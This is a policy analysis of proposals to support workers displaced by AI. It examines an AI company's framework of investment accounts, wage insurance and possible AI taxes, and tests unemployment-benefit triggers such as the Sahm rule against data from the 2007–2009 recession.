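Election-year competition has produced many proposals for workers, which Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls "a soup, not a plan". One of the more organized is Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (June 2026), which matches its proposals to the level of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, and easier entry to licensed occupations |
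| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for people who have used them up or never qualified, and rules or incentives to slow the loss of jobs |
| Above any past peak | Long-term income support, new taxes, and perhaps a basic income or a public fund that invests in AI |

The investment accounts would build on the "Trump Accounts", which the federal government opens for children, with a $1,000 deposit for those born from 2025 to 2028. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* notes that Anthropic's version would also cover workers whose jobs are exposed to AI and let them withdraw money when they change careers. But $1,000 growing at 5% a year above inflation would be worth only about $2,400 after 18 years. Anthropic accepts that the accounts could not make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

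Anthropic also suggests funding the accounts partly with shares in AI companies. This would give ordinary people a stake in the industry's profits, but it would also give millions of voters a financial reason to oppose rules that lower the value of those shares.

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If a worker's pay falls from $60,000 a year to $45,000 and the scheme covers half the loss, she would receive $7,500 a year for a limited time. This gives her a reason to accept the new job instead of waiting for one that pays as well as her last. Anthropic cites American research suggesting that such a scheme pays for itself, because people claim less unemployment pay and owe more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging, so a trial in a few states would be a sensible start.

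For the most extreme case, the company lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but says it is not yet ready to recommend any. A tax on AI use would be the easiest to connect with job losses. But it would discourage uses that make people richer, such as tutoring or drug research, and a fixed charge per unit of text would take up a larger share of the price as AI got cheaper. A tax on profits would not affect useful but unprofitable services, though companies can move profits abroad more easily than they can conceal sales to American customers.

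### An unemployment trigger tested on the 2007–2009 recession

Skladany proposes passing a law now that would start extra unemployment benefits if job losses mounted. The United States already has a version of this in the Extended Benefits programme of 1970, which lengthens payments when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic points out that the programme's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well.

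A better trigger needs a measure that is quick, familiar and hard to manipulate. The national unemployment rate comes out every month, and a legislature can use either its level or, as the economist Claudia Sahm suggested in 2019, its rise. Under her rule, payments begin when the average rate over three months is at least half a percentage point above the lowest such average in the previous year. Labour's share of income is a poor choice, because the government publishes it quarterly and revises it, and it can fall in a boom when profits grow faster than wages.

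The recession that began in December 2007 is a good test because unemployment was slow to rise at first and then reached 10%. The table applies four rules to the revised official figures, using three-month averages.

| Rule for starting extra benefits | First met | Months after the recession began | First month the rule is no longer met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of at least 5% | March 2008 | 3 | January 2016 |
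| Unemployment of at least 6.5% | December 2008 | 12 | May 2014 |
| Unemployment of at least 10% | Never | – | – |
| A rise of 0.5 points from the year's low | February 2008 | 2 | June 2010 |

Anthropic offers 10% unemployment as a description of a bad recession, not as wording for a statute. A legislature that had copied the figure into law would have helped almost nobody in the recession that ended in June 2009, because the monthly rate reached 10% only once, that October. The figures first published were slightly higher and would have just met the rule, so a law also has to specify which version of the data counts.

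The 6.5% rule would have started a year late. Congress acted sooner without any trigger, voting for emergency benefits at the end of June 2008. With only the 6.5% rule, well over two million people would have used up their ordinary benefits between March 2008 and January 2009.

Sahm's rule would have started payments in March 2008, when the February figures came out, more than three months before Congress acted. But it would have stopped them in the summer of 2010, with unemployment still at 9.4%, because it compares unemployment with its low over the previous year, which by then was high too. The law therefore needs a separate rule for stopping. It could continue the benefits for at least a year, and after that until average unemployment came within 1.5 points of its level before the rise. Under that rule, payments would have lasted until October 2014. The programme Congress passed lapsed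 for seven weeks in the summer of 2010 while senators argued about the cost, and it ended in December 2013.

Acting early means some false alarms. In July 2024 the average unemployment rate stood 0.53 points above its low, although unemployment was only 4.3%, and no recession followed. Part of the rise came from more people looking for work. If two million people had used up their ordinary benefits during the year and each had then drawn 13 extra weeks at $470 a week, the mistake would have cost about $12 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. A rule triggered at 5% unemployment would have produced a much longer false alarm, since the average stayed at or above 5% from early 1974 until mid-1997, through several booms.

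AI might also destroy jobs too slowly to trigger the Sahm rule, which requires a rise in unemployment of about 0.5 points within a year. If unemployment rose by 0.3 points a year, it would go from 4.3% to 7.3% in a decade without triggering the rule. A law could cover this case by starting benefits when unemployment either meets the Sahm threshold or reaches 6.5%.

No trigger would help people who do not qualify for unemployment insurance. Workers need recent earnings to claim it, so new graduates who cannot find a first job get nothing, even though AI seems to have affected early-career workers most clearly. Anthropic proposes monthly payments to people entering the labour market who can document a long search for work. A committee mainly worried about AI should put these payments in the same law as the trigger.

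### Whether such laws are premature

One argument for waiting is that researchers have found only small effects. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of scenarios based on work by the economist Anton Korinek and others, also gives some support for waiting. In these scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range even when AI roughly doubles the normal rate of economic growth. Knowledge workers lose out only when growth is faster than any in history, and society would then be much richer and better able to help them.

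Congress might also choose the wrong remedy. A tax credit for keeping staff could save jobs in a short downturn, but it could also prop up unproductive companies. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent change worse by tying people's income more closely to jobs that are disappearing.

These are good reasons to hold off on a basic income or new taxes on AI. They are much weaker reasons to hold off on automatic unemployment benefits, which cost nothing until they are triggered. The "historical range" also includes the 10% unemployment of 2009. According to Anthropic, economists found after the last two recessions that longer benefits had done little to discourage people from looking for work and had helped families keep up essential spending.

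AI's effect on jobs could also become hard to reverse in the next recession. In a discussion on 12 November, Furman said he feared that companies would lay people off and then use AI instead of rehiring them. "That terrifies me," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. In Krugman (2026), *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman*, the transcript of that discussion, Bernstein says the AI boom is probably a bubble and worries about how much companies are borrowing to build data centres. Krugman expects that the White House and Congress would fail to agree on any response if the boom collapsed within two years. Furman thought Trump might want to send out cheques, as he did during the pandemic. With an automatic trigger, support for workers would not depend on politicians agreeing to act.

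Even if Congress passes the trigger, payments could be late because the states have to make them. Many still use old computer systems that took months to start emergency benefits during the pandemic and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Congress should fund their replacement now, so that people don't wait months for help after the trigger is met.
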